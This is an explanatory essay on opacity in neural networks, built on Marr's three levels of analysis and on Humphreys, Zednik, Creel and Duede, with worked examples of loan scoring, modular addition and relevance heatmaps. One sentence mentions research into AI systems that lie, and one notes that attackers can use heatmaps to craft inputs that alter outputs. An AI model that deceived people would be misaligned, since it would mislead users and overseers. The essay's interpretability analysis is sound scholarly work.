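# Functional, algorithmic and implementation opacity in neural networks: Marr's three levels applied

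## What opacity is, and what Marr's three levels are

In the philosophy of computing, a system is opaque to people who do not know the elements needed to explain what it does, and transparent to those who do. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing systems, are the usual example, because their engineers can inspect every number inside them and still often cannot explain what the networks do.

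This ignorance takes three forms. Someone may not know what function a network computes, or what in the world that function corresponds to (functional opacity). Someone who knows the function may not know how the network computes it (algorithmic opacity), or which parts of the network or the machine carry out that procedure, and how (implementation opacity). The division comes from the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982), his book on how brains and machines see.

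### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that starts from a list of numbers called inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It is made of simple units, usually called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the units in the next layer. With this rule, a unit with weights 2 and −1 turns inputs of 3 and 4 into 6 − 4 = 2, so its activation is 2; inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so its activation is 0. The whole calculation from inputs to output is called the forward pass. Once the network is trained, its weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

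A neural network's weights are set by training, not written by hand. Engineers typically start with random weights, run the network on an example, measure how far the output is from the answer they wanted, and have a program shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI said that it designs the rules of training, but not the particular behaviours that result from billions of adjusted weights.

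### Why a system open to inspection can be a black box

Very small networks are not opaque. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which in its simplest form outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs, both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute OR. In both cases, the two weights and the threshold are enough to explain what the network does.

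Large networks are different, even though their makers can just as easily print every weight and compute any activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the trained network consists of millions of weights. Yet nobody they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights and the elementary operations.

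A neural network can be a "black box" even when all its numbers are available, because having them doesn't tell us what they do together. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrowed an illustration of this from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no way of recognising turbulence or temperature in it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes the same point about networks. Someone with the weights and an image could trace thousands of neurons' responses and predict the classification, but still not know why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed.

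Zednik (2019) gives a more specific reason in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the values of others. Deep networks also often learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights, so someone who wants to know about those representations will not find them in a list of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording thought the difficulty might be permanent for networks that do complicated things. Their argument is about compression. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 ways, but nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go. In the work they surveyed, networks that classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. They reasoned that a network that copes with a complicated world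 has to store much of the complication, so a description short enough to grasp will leave out too much to work. This is a good argument against a short *complete* description, but a weaker one against explanations of single behaviours, which can ignore most of the network. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that an intermediate language for describing trained networks might one day be found.

### Humphreys' definition

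Most later discussion of opacity in machine learning starts from a definition Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if, at t, there is some "epistemically relevant" element of the process that X does not know. Opacity therefore depends on the agent and the time. One mathematician may need a step of a proof spelled out that another finds too trivial to count, and a network that nobody understands this year may be transparent to some people next year, once somebody works out its procedure. The definition is also strict, since a single unknown relevant element makes a process opaque, but Humphreys noted that readers could construct notions of partial and full opacity.

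He added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Zednik takes the impossibility to be practical, depending on the agent's time, money and computing power. If that is right, better tools can reduce the number of essentially opaque processes, and nobody can tell from the definition alone whether a given network is beyond human understanding or only beyond present methods.

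Speed is probably irrelevant here. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the notion to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. The same is true of the simplest sum on a modern computer, as Creel had already objected to Humphreys, yet anyone can understand that sum afterwards from the code and the logs. An engineer with a full recording of a language model's forward pass and a year to read it would still face the same problem as with Weinberg's tape.

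Humphreys' definition of opacity relies on the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", but he said only that what counts as one depends on the kind of process. For Zednik, an element may be a step between input and output or a momentary change of state, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. In the same computer, the relevant elements might be magnetised registers, strings of binary digits, or a goal that one of those strings represents. Which of them matters depends on the explanation somebody wants, and this dependence is useful for sorting kinds of ignorance. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys' definition too narrow even for simulations, though he agrees that the sheer number of computations contributes to opacity.

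### Opacity that troubles experts

Under this definition, the agent may lack the knowledge for any reason. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine "thinks"*, separated three sources of opacity: companies and states keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and even people who can read code cannot understand machine learning at the scale at which it works. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies the last of these as a variant of Humphreys' notion and fairly criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity.

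Disclosure deals with secrecy and education deals with lack of training, but neither helps a researcher who already has all the weights and a doctorate in the subject. Creel therefore sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and focuses on the opacity that troubles "skilled and knowledgeable creators and users", which is the only kind that Marr's levels help with.

### The three levels and the cash register

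Marr held that completely understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, each with its own questions. He called the top level "computational", but "functional" is clearer because all three levels concern computation.

| Level | Marr's name for it | Marr's questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Computational theory | What is the goal of the computation, why is it the appropriate one, and what is the logic of the strategy for reaching it? |
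| Algorithmic | Representation and algorithm | What represents the input and the output, and what algorithm turns one into the other? |
| Implementation | Hardware implementation | What physically realizes the representation and the algorithm? |

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7 whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Marr explained why the register adds rather than multiplies by showing that the rules we expect a shop to follow correspond to the algebraic properties of addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should add nothing to the price of something else. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. A customer who buys an item and returns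 it should end up having spent nothing.

Marr's four rules do not strictly define addition, although he wrote that they do. A shop that cubed its prices, added the cubes and charged the cube root of the result would obey all four rules, but would charge about £1.26 for two £1 loaves. With a further rule that any number of £1 items costs that number of pounds, only addition fits for prices in whole pounds. Marr's larger point still holds, but an argument about why a system computes something has to be quite exact to single out one function.

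Readers of Marr often overlook the question of why a system computes the function it does. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist on this question and locate the answer in the system's surroundings. For example, a brain circuit that controls eye movements takes in the eye's velocity and outputs its position. The circuit computes integration because position is the integral of velocity. Someone who examined the circuit and ignored the eye could describe the function without seeing the reason for it.

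At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation and a procedure that works on it. A register might use decimal digits and the method children learn at school. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, which gives 62. In binary, 37 is 100101, and carrying works differently. Each notation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to see. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 in decimal, and whether it is a power of 2 in binary. Numbers appear at both the functional and algorithmic levels, which can make the boundary look unclear. Bechtel and Shagrir place the fact that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers at the functional level, and the choice of numerals at the algorithmic level.

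The implementation level is the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, says a register can hold a decimal digit as the position of a metal wheel with ten notches or as electrical states in a digital circuit.

Marr's levels are levels of *analysis*, as Bechtel and Shagrir stress, and all three apply to the same machine at once. They are not levels of organization, in which smaller things make up bigger ones, as cells make up organs. The layers of a neural network are not levels in Marr's sense either.

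Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, described four levels, because it separated the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that implements them. *Vision* merged these two levels, leaving three. The distinction matters for neural networks, because "implementation" can refer to the weights and activations or to the chips they run on.

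### Multiple realizability

The register illustrates what philosophers call multiple realizability, because many algorithms can compute the same function and each algorithm can be realized in many ways. Marr noted that even with the numerals fixed, there are usually several procedures to choose from, and one may be faster while another tolerates errors better. Creel points out that programmers can also write the same algorithm in different languages and arrange the parts of the program differently. According to McClamrock, the important point is that the higher-level explanation would account for the behaviour whichever alternative was in place, and it matters little whether all the alternatives exist.

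A machine can therefore be understood at one level and remain opaque at another. A customer who knows that the till adds cannot infer whether it adds in decimal or binary, and a programmer who knows that it carries decimal digits cannot infer whether it uses wheels or transistors. A full wiring diagram does determine which procedure the machine follows, but someone reading the diagram may not recognise it. Marr took the levels to be coupled, though "only loosely", so knowledge at one level still gives hints about the others. Brains form connections easily and have roughly ten thousand times as many of them as nerve cells, which favours algorithms that do many things at once. Connections are harder to add in conventional computers, which often do better one step at a time. Later critics have disputed how separate the levels are.

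### The learning algorithm and the learned algorithm

A cash register's designer chose the algorithm it follows. For a neural network, "the algorithm" can mean either the learning algorithm, which sets the weights through repeated small updates during training, or the learned algorithm, which is whatever procedure the trained network follows from input to output. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm and teach it to students, but knowing it reveals little about how a trained network works, because much the same learning algorithm can produce a network that plays Go and one that sorts photographs.

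Marr's book left out learning almost entirely. His former collaborator Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called this a surprising omission and proposed a new level for learning above the functional one, with evolution above that. He argued that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can build another system that recognises them, even without understanding the algorithm it learns. In a remark that Poggio printed with the paper, Keith Nishihara suggested instead that learning has its own functional, algorithmic and implementation levels, alongside those of the resulting skill.

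Nishihara's version suits neural networks better. Training has a function (find weights that give small errors on the examples), an algorithm (the weight updates) and an implementation (code running on chips). Someone can know all three and still not know the trained network's own function, algorithm or implementation. Knowing how a network came about is different from knowing what it does, but Poggio's ordering makes the first look like a more abstract form of the second. Knowing about the training may be enough for an engineer who wants to build a similar network, but it will not explain why the original misread a particular photograph.

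A small network that adds on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12, illustrates the difference. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that networks trained on this kind of sum learn to add by rotating around a circle. They had to examine the networks' internals to find this algorithm, and not every network that gives the same sums uses it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, kept the training examples fixed, made small changes to the networks' settings and starting weights, and got networks that add by a different procedure.

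## How Marr's levels became kinds of opacity

Marr devised his levels to explain vision and did not write about opacity. But each level comes with questions about a machine, and a person who cannot answer them lacks a particular kind of knowledge about it. Under Humphreys' definition, that lack is opacity. Two philosophers, Zednik in 2019 and Creel in 2020, connected Marr's levels to opacity in this way, but they divided the subject differently. Zednik kept all three levels and asked who needs the answers. Creel started from what there is to know about a piece of software, and her division leaves out Marr's top level.

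### Four questions about one program

Zednik splits Marr's functional level into two questions: what a system does and why it does it. The algorithmic level concerns how the system does it, and the implementation level concerns where in the physical machine the work happens.

His running example is a program that a bank uses to judge loan applications. A learning algorithm has correlated previous applicants' income, age and home address with whether they repaid on time. The program takes a new applicant's details, under headings such as INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS, and outputs a number called RISK.

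Answering the what-question means specifying a function *f* that gives the value of RISK for every possible record. This describes only the program. The why-question also concerns the world outside, where a regularity *f′* connects people's actual circumstances with the actual risk of lending to them. Zednik, adapting a picture from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, holds that answering the why-question means showing that *f* corresponds to *f′*. If *r* is the convention that turns facts about people into entries in the system, the correspondence is *f(r(x)) ≈ r(f′(x))*. This means that scoring the record of applicant *x* gives about the same number as recording that applicant's actual risk.

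The how-question is about how the program gets from the record to the score. The program passes through intermediate states *s₁, s₂, … sₙ*, and these states and the transitions between them make up the procedure the trained system follows. Zednik warns against confusing this procedure with the learning algorithm. The where-question is about which physical components hold the states and carry out the transitions.

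Zednik illustrates the how-question with an invented case. The loan program might combine an applicant's entries into categories that roughly match character traits, such as "persevering" or "foolhardy", and is unlikely to just add up age and income in fixed proportions. It could class an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, even if a bank employee would see nothing unusual about them. An engineer who knew about that category could change its influence on the score. Zednik acknowledges that real networks may have categories that match no word in any language.

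On Zednik's account, people answer how- and where-questions by looking inside the system, but answer what- and why-questions by "looking out" at its surroundings. Some of the missing knowledge is therefore outside the system, although the black box metaphor suggests that it is all inside. Someone could inspect every part of the loan program and still not know whether its scores are related to repayment.

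### The people around the loan program

Zednik takes his cast from a 2018 taxonomy by Tomsett and colleagues, which lists six roles that people can have around a machine-learning system.

The bank teller who enters an application is an *operator*, and asks what the program does. She has to know to enter a date of birth as YYYYMMDD, and that RISK is the output to pass on. The employee in the back office who grants or refuses the loan is an *executor*. He receives a value such as 0.794 and has to know that it indicates a relatively high risk. If the bank scored creditworthiness instead, the same number would favour the applicant. Zednik assigns executors the why-question because they have to connect the program's states with something in the world.

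The applicant is the *decision-subject*, and the earlier customers whose records were used in training are *data-subjects*. According to Zednik, both groups ask why-questions. The applicant wants to know which facts about her counted against her, and an earlier customer may want to know what personal information the training data contain. Zednik links these questions to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, but notes that lawyers dispute how much of a "right to explanation" it grants. He finds it reasonable that the law should cover only why-questions, because people own their data, while the company owns the data structures and processes that manipulate them.

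A regulator who checks the program for discrimination is an *examiner*. She needs to know whether it has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. Zednik also treats this as a why-question.

The *creators* ask how and where questions. Software engineers who want to correct the discrimination must know which variables inside the program produce it. Hardware engineers must know which components carry out which operations. The where question can matter even though most machine learning runs on standard chips. Zednik gives the example of self-driving cars whose networks run on specialised "neuromorphic" hardware. After a fatal crash, investigators might have to recover the car's last data from a system that no longer works.

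He extends the where-question to customers who want to know which country holds their data, since privacy law differs between countries. The location matters legally, but nobody could use it to explain a score, so it seems hard to count not knowing it as opacity in Humphreys' sense.

Most of these roles exist even for Marr's cash register. Cashiers operate it, customers are its decision-subjects, engineers create it and tax auditors examine it. It has no data-subjects, because nobody trained it on data from earlier customers.

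Zednik concludes that there are "many Black Box Problems". The same program can be clear to a bank teller but opaque to a regulator, and a tool that helps one of them may not help the other. Heatmaps, which mark the influential parts of an input, mostly help people with what- and why-questions, while engineers with how-questions need methods that find representations inside the network.

I think the general conclusion is sound, but the matching of people to questions is looser than it looks.

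The teller who knows the date format still knows far less than someone who knows *f*, which covers every possible record. The applicant's "why was I refused?" concerns a single output, whereas Marr's "why addition?" concerns the choice of function, and a person could answer one without being able to answer the other. Zednik also wavers over examiners, assigning them why-questions in the body of his paper and how-questions in its conclusion. This is understandable, because an examiner may need to ask both. Suppose the application form does not ask for place of birth. A regulator could use scores and census data to show that foreign-born applicants fare worse, but she would have to look inside the program to learn whether it infers birthplace from home address.

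The list of roles isn't fixed either. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which cites Zednik on stakeholders' differing needs, notes that the field has no standard terminology for stakeholders. It separates what should be explained, to whom, and how, so a person's job doesn't by itself determine what should be explained to them. Zednik's four questions are still useful under this separation, because they classify the missing knowledge regardless of who lacks it.

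### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel wrote about scientific computing, where the people who face opacity are physicists and climate modellers who know their software well. She therefore classifies opacity by what there is to know about a program rather than by people's roles.

*Functional transparency* is "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole". A person who has it can know the high-level, logical rules that turn a system's input into its output, and so which algorithm the program instantiates. Even programs built without machine learning can lack it. Climate modellers build large models by joining smaller ones for oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and they add "kludges", local fixes that make the code work but have no theoretical basis. The model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm while the kludges change what it does. In genetic programming, a computer breeds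 programs by swapping and mutating their pieces, and the programmers may know only the class of algorithm that has emerged.

*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. Creel requires knowledge of how the program's parts relate to one another. Being able to read the code is not enough, nor is following it from one input to one output, because the easiest path to follow may lead straight to an error message. Her example is the Dark Energy Survey, whose scientists implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors, and they had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the packages agreed. Before the comparison, they knew which model they wanted to compute but did not know that the code departed from it.

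*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. It can expose hardware faults, such as bits flipped by cosmic rays, and faults in the data. For example, some American courts use scores that predict reoffending partly from a defendant's previous arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores will be biased too. Creel argues that nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code alone, because they would need to know how the data was produced.

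Creel also counts discoveries about training data as gains in run transparency. In her example, Google researchers produced images of what a network had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, and the images included parts of arms. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it. A complete log of the network classifying one photograph would not contain the photographs it was trained on, so for a neural network "the run" has to include the training run as well as the later use.

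### How the two schemes line up

Creel explains in a footnote that her forms of transparency draw on the concepts in classical computation from which Marr developed his levels. Functional transparency resembles his algorithmic level, and run transparency resembles his implementation level. She doesn't match structural transparency to any of his levels, and none of her forms corresponds to his functional level.

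Creel's three types of transparency do not match Marr's three levels one to one, although *Contextual Trust* (2023), a philosophical study of trust that applies her account to explainable AI, describes them as mirroring the levels. A one-to-one match would make functional transparency knowledge of what a program computes and why, but *Contextual Trust* explains it as knowledge of the algorithm.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard glosses Creel's forms with one word each: algorithmic, software and hardware. His gloss makes the correspondence easier to see.

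| Marr's level | Zednik's question | Creel's transparency | Søgaard's gloss of Creel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ("computational") | What? Why? | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Algorithmic | How? | Functional | Algorithmic |
| No separate level | No separate question | Structural | Software |
| Implementation | Where? | Run | Hardware |

The rows match only roughly. Code sits between the algorithm and the hardware, about where Marr and Poggio had put mechanisms in their earlier four-level scheme. "Hardware" is also too narrow for run transparency, which includes the input data. Those data supply part of what is missing from the top row. For example, arrest records are a skewed measure of crime. This is a fact about how the program's inputs relate to the world, and Zednik would treat it as part of a why-question. Creel's scheme therefore covers the world outside the program, but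 only through the data of a particular run. It has no place for the question of whether a program computes the right function for its task.

Writers disagree about which of Marr's levels a neural network's weights belong to. Zednik discusses weights and activations under the how-question and reserves the where-question for physical components. Others count the weights as part of what implements the algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines implementation as realization in "a physical or software medium", which could include both weights and chips.

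Both approaches remain in use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research in explainable AI roughly by Marr's levels. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) apply Creel's forms of opacity to astronomy. They also list other ways of dividing opacity, such as Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns, and Emily Sullivan's distinction between internal and external opacity.

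### The word "functional"

Creel warned that "functional" can mean many things, and that she did not mean an analysis of how a system's parts relate, which belongs to structural transparency. Other writers have applied the word to each of Marr's three levels. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* uses "functional role or goal" for the top level. Many psychologists who model human inference as statistically optimal, quoted by Bechtel and Shagrir, also place people's "functional capacities" there. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, the "computational functional" level corresponds to Marr's algorithmic level, while "organismic functions" belong to what Marr called implementation. Zednik at one point contrasts "functional" variables inside a system with physical ones, which also puts the word at the algorithmic level.

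*Contextual Trust* explains that Creel means "functional in the mathematical sense of function", but that doesn't settle the matter, because a mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs. A customer who knows only that a cash register adds knows its mathematical function but doesn't have functional transparency in Creel's sense.

The word "algorithm" also shifts between Marr's levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) places its "universal abstract algorithm" at Marr's computational level, because networks with different internal circuits share it.

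From here on, "functional" refers to Marr's top level, including in "functional opacity". The exception is Creel's phrase "functional transparency", which keeps her meaning, so a lack of it is *algorithmic* opacity. Neither Zednik nor Creel uses functional, algorithmic and implementation opacity as a set of labels.

### Duede's application to deep networks

The philosopher Eamon Duede has applied Creel's scheme to deep networks, which have many layers, in several papers. He calls her functional transparency "algorithmic", which avoids the ambiguity. The most detailed case is in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, where Duede and Davey (2024) ask when a computer's output can give people mathematical knowledge that rests on reason alone.

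Duede and Davey start with the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to checking 1,834 graphs, which took a computer over a month. No human can survey the resulting proof. But Appel and Haken knew the rules the program used to check each graph and how the code carried them out, so the program was both algorithmically and structurally transparent to them. Duede and Davey follow the philosopher Tyler Burge in thinking that such a machine does its users' own reasoning for them, and that its output can therefore give them purely rational grounds for belief.

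Suppose that mathematicians train a network on both four-colourable and non-four-colourable graphs, and that it has never misclassified one. In about a minute, it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. The mathematicians might be able to tell which graph it is processing, but not how it classifies it. Duede and Davey accept that the mathematicians would have strong inductive grounds for believing the four-colour theorem, much as they might trust a genius with an excellent record whose explanations they can't understand. But the network's output alone would not give them mathematical knowledge.

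Here, the mathematicians lack knowledge of the trained network, which is "opaque at the algorithmic level and, thus, at the structural level". The procedure for training it is transparent in both senses, and students in a first course often write the code themselves. Not knowing why one training run produced these particular weights is a further kind of opacity, which Søgaard calls training-opacity.

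The distinction between the two procedures matters because writers who apply Marr's levels to machine learning often combine them or choose only one. Creel's functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the learned one, though she encourages others to subdivide it. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* likewise puts both at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed that applied the levels to learning. For a network that learns to choose rewarding actions, they put the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level and software choices, such as the network's architecture, at the implementation level. Engineers know all of this, so by this scheme alone a deep network would look largely transparent, even if nobody could explain anything it did after training.

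### Does algorithmic opacity entail structural opacity?

Duede ties structural opacity to algorithmic opacity more closely in 2022 than in 2023. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) says that networks lack algorithmic transparency and "as a result" structural transparency, while *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede 2023) says that they lack the first and "also" the second. According to the 2023 paper, algorithmic opacity prevents researchers from directly evaluating *whether* a network's units and weights relate to aspects of the thing it models, and structural opacity prevents them from evaluating *how*. If these are different obstacles, inferring structural opacity from algorithmic opacity requires an argument.

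Duede and Davey use a definition that supplies one. A program is structurally transparent if people can survey its code and understand how the code generates results according to the algorithm it instantiates. A person who does not know the algorithm cannot know how the code follows it. On this definition the "thus" is valid, but we learn nothing further about networks from it, because structural opacity follows from the meaning of the words.

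Under the same definition, algorithmic opacity entails structural opacity, so structural transparency entails algorithmic transparency, and anyone who understood how the code worked would also understand the algorithm. Creel attributes that view to Humphreys and rejects it, because she holds that a person can have any of her three forms of transparency without the others. Duede and Davey use her terms but add a connection between them that she denies. *Contextual Trust* takes the middle position that source code may sometimes reveal the algorithm, but the algorithm is less likely to reveal the code.

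Part of the disagreement comes from Creel's own wording. She defines structural transparency as knowing how code realizes an algorithm, but also describes it as understanding how the code "brings about the result of the program", and that description does not mention an algorithm. Consider a short program that starts with 13 and 12. It repeatedly halves the left number, dropping any remainder, and doubles the right one:

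| Left | Right | Add the right number? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | Yes, 13 is odd |
| 6 | 24 | No, 6 is even |
| 3 | 48 | Yes, 3 is odd |
| 1 | 96 | Yes, 1 is odd |

The total is 12 + 48 + 96 = 156, which is 13 × 12. A reader could explain exactly how each line contributes to 156 and still not see that the program multiplies by splitting 13 into 8 + 4 + 1. This reader knows the algorithm if it is described as a series of steps, but not if it is described by the principle that organises them.

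The same ambiguity affects networks. The forward pass is an algorithm, and engineers understand the code that carries it out, so at this fine grain a trained network is both algorithmically and structurally transparent. Duede and Davey accept that it is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense". At a coarser grain, nobody knows the rules by which their imagined network judges a graph, or therefore how its weights realize those rules. The inference works if both kinds of opacity concern the same description of the algorithm and the weights count as the code. Duede treats the weights as code when he describes structural opacity as not knowing how they implement what the network has learned. Creel is less definite. She says that someone who can trace every neuron's response in a small network does in one sense know how the code instantiates the algorithm, and she concludes only that functional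 transparency is missing.

Even at the coarser grain, the inference applies only to complete knowledge. Creel counts the ability to trace a climate model's success or failure to one sub-model as a version of structural transparency, and modellers can do this without understanding the algorithm of the whole model. Researchers can have similarly partial knowledge of a neural network. Zednik describes an experiment in which researchers removed trees from generated pictures of churches by switching off the units associated with trees, although they did not know the network's whole procedure for making a picture.

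The premise also has a problem. Duede writes that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops autonomously during training. But researchers can still discover an algorithm that developed this way. The networks that learned to add by rotating around a circle also developed their method in training, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out. Duede and Davey say more cautiously that identifying the rules is "in general" impossible, and researchers may still be unable to do for a large network what they have done for one small network.

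Structural opacity can remain even after researchers find the algorithm. Someone can know that a network adds by rotation without knowing which weights perform the rotation. In ordinary software, the algorithm is easy to distinguish from its implementation, because a programmer can rewrite the code and keep the algorithm. The distinction is harder to draw in a trained network, where the weights both determine the procedure and carry it out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, so an explanation of how one works may have parts that belong to both.

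## Functional opacity, or not knowing what a network computes and why

Functional opacity has two parts, which correspond to Zednik's what- and why-questions. Someone may not know *f*, the function that maps a network's input states to its output states, or *f′*, the regularity in the world that *f* tracks.

Someone can know a lot about what a network computes and little about why, or the reverse. A bank that kept every score its loan program gave would know *f* for all its past applicants, but might not know whether the scores followed their finances or just the part of town they lived in. A camera user may know that the focus follows faces but not know what the camera does with a drawing of a face.

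He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe that research on interpreting networks has mostly concerned implementation and left the functional level relatively unexplored. One of their examples is deception by AI systems. Besides looking for the parts of a network that produce lies, researchers have to define lying for such a system and find out what leads it to lie.

### Why tests leave the function open

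Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours instead of 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. If an engineer checks a network on 30% of them, or 3,831 pairs, and every answer is right, the network could still give any of 113 answers on each of the other 8,938 pairs. Addition modulo 113 is therefore only one of 113⁸⁹³⁸ functions that agree with every check, and that number has more than 18,000 digits.

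Suppose the engineer picked her test pairs at random and kept them out of training. If the network were wrong on 1% of all pairs, the chance of her sample missing all of those errors would be less than one in a billion billion. She can therefore be confident that the network is right on almost all pairs, though her sample would have a 70% chance of missing a single wrong pair.

She could check the remaining pairs for this network in a moment, but checking every input quickly becomes impossible as inputs get larger. There are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Even a complete table of answers would leave *f* partly opaque to a reader who did not notice that the entries were sums.

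A random sample also supports conclusions only about the collection it came from. In a well-known story, which Zednik calls "probably apocryphal", a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The photographs showed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. More photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the mistake, because the network's *f* gave the right answer every time by tracking a link between weather and labels that existed only in those photographs. One picture of a friendly tank under cloud could have revealed this, but someone would first have had to suspect that the weather mattered.

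### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

Engineers know what they trained a network to do, but the network may compute a different function. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends starting from the training objective, because people define it explicitly and understand it well, and this is a sensible way to form hypotheses. But training only looks for weights that give small errors on the examples, and many functions do that. In the tank story, sorting by allegiance and sorting by weather both give no errors on the training photographs, so the objective cannot favour either. Which of them a network learns depends on other things, such as its design and its starting weights.

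Networks trained on the same objective can also learn similar but not identical functions. GPT-2 and Pythia are small language models, both trained to predict the next word of a text. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared them on about 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had also completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The probabilities that the two models gave to people's answers had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, so the models could still disagree about particular words. Both matched people much less closely, with a best rank correlation of about 0.45 between a model's probabilities and how often people chose each word. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn psychologists against treating such models as interchangeable, mainly because they reach their probabilities in different ways.

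### Heatmaps

If neither tests nor the objective settle what a network computes, researchers can examine what it responds to in a particular input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by dividing responsibility for one output among the parts of the input. It works backwards through the network:

1. Run the network on an image and record the activation of every unit.
2. Take the output score that needs explaining, such as the score for "this is a 2".
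3. Divide that score among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed.
4. Repeat the division layer by layer until every pixel has a share, then colour the pixels by their shares.

In the simplest version, unit *j* receives the relevance *Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ*, where *aⱼ* is the unit's activation, *wⱼₖ* is the weight on its connection to unit *k* in the next layer, and *Rₖ* is the relevance already assigned to *k*. The sum over *i* covers all the units that feed into *k*.

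In a small example network, two input pixels have brightness 2 and 1, and two units, A and B, connect them to the output. Unit A computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and unit B computes 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. The output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14, of which A contributed 8 and B contributed 6. Each pixel supplied half of A's activation, so each gets 4 of A's 8. The first pixel supplied all of B's activation, so it also gets B's 6. The first pixel's total is 10 and the second's is 4, which add up to the output of 14.

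Zednik regards such heatmaps as fine-grained descriptions of *f*. If the loan program gave a suspiciously high score, a heatmap of the record could point the teller to a badly formatted date of birth rather than a harmless misspelling in the surname. Engineers could use one to find out whether the edges of an image matter, and save memory by discarding them if they don't. Attackers could use one to choose small changes that would alter the output but that people would overlook.

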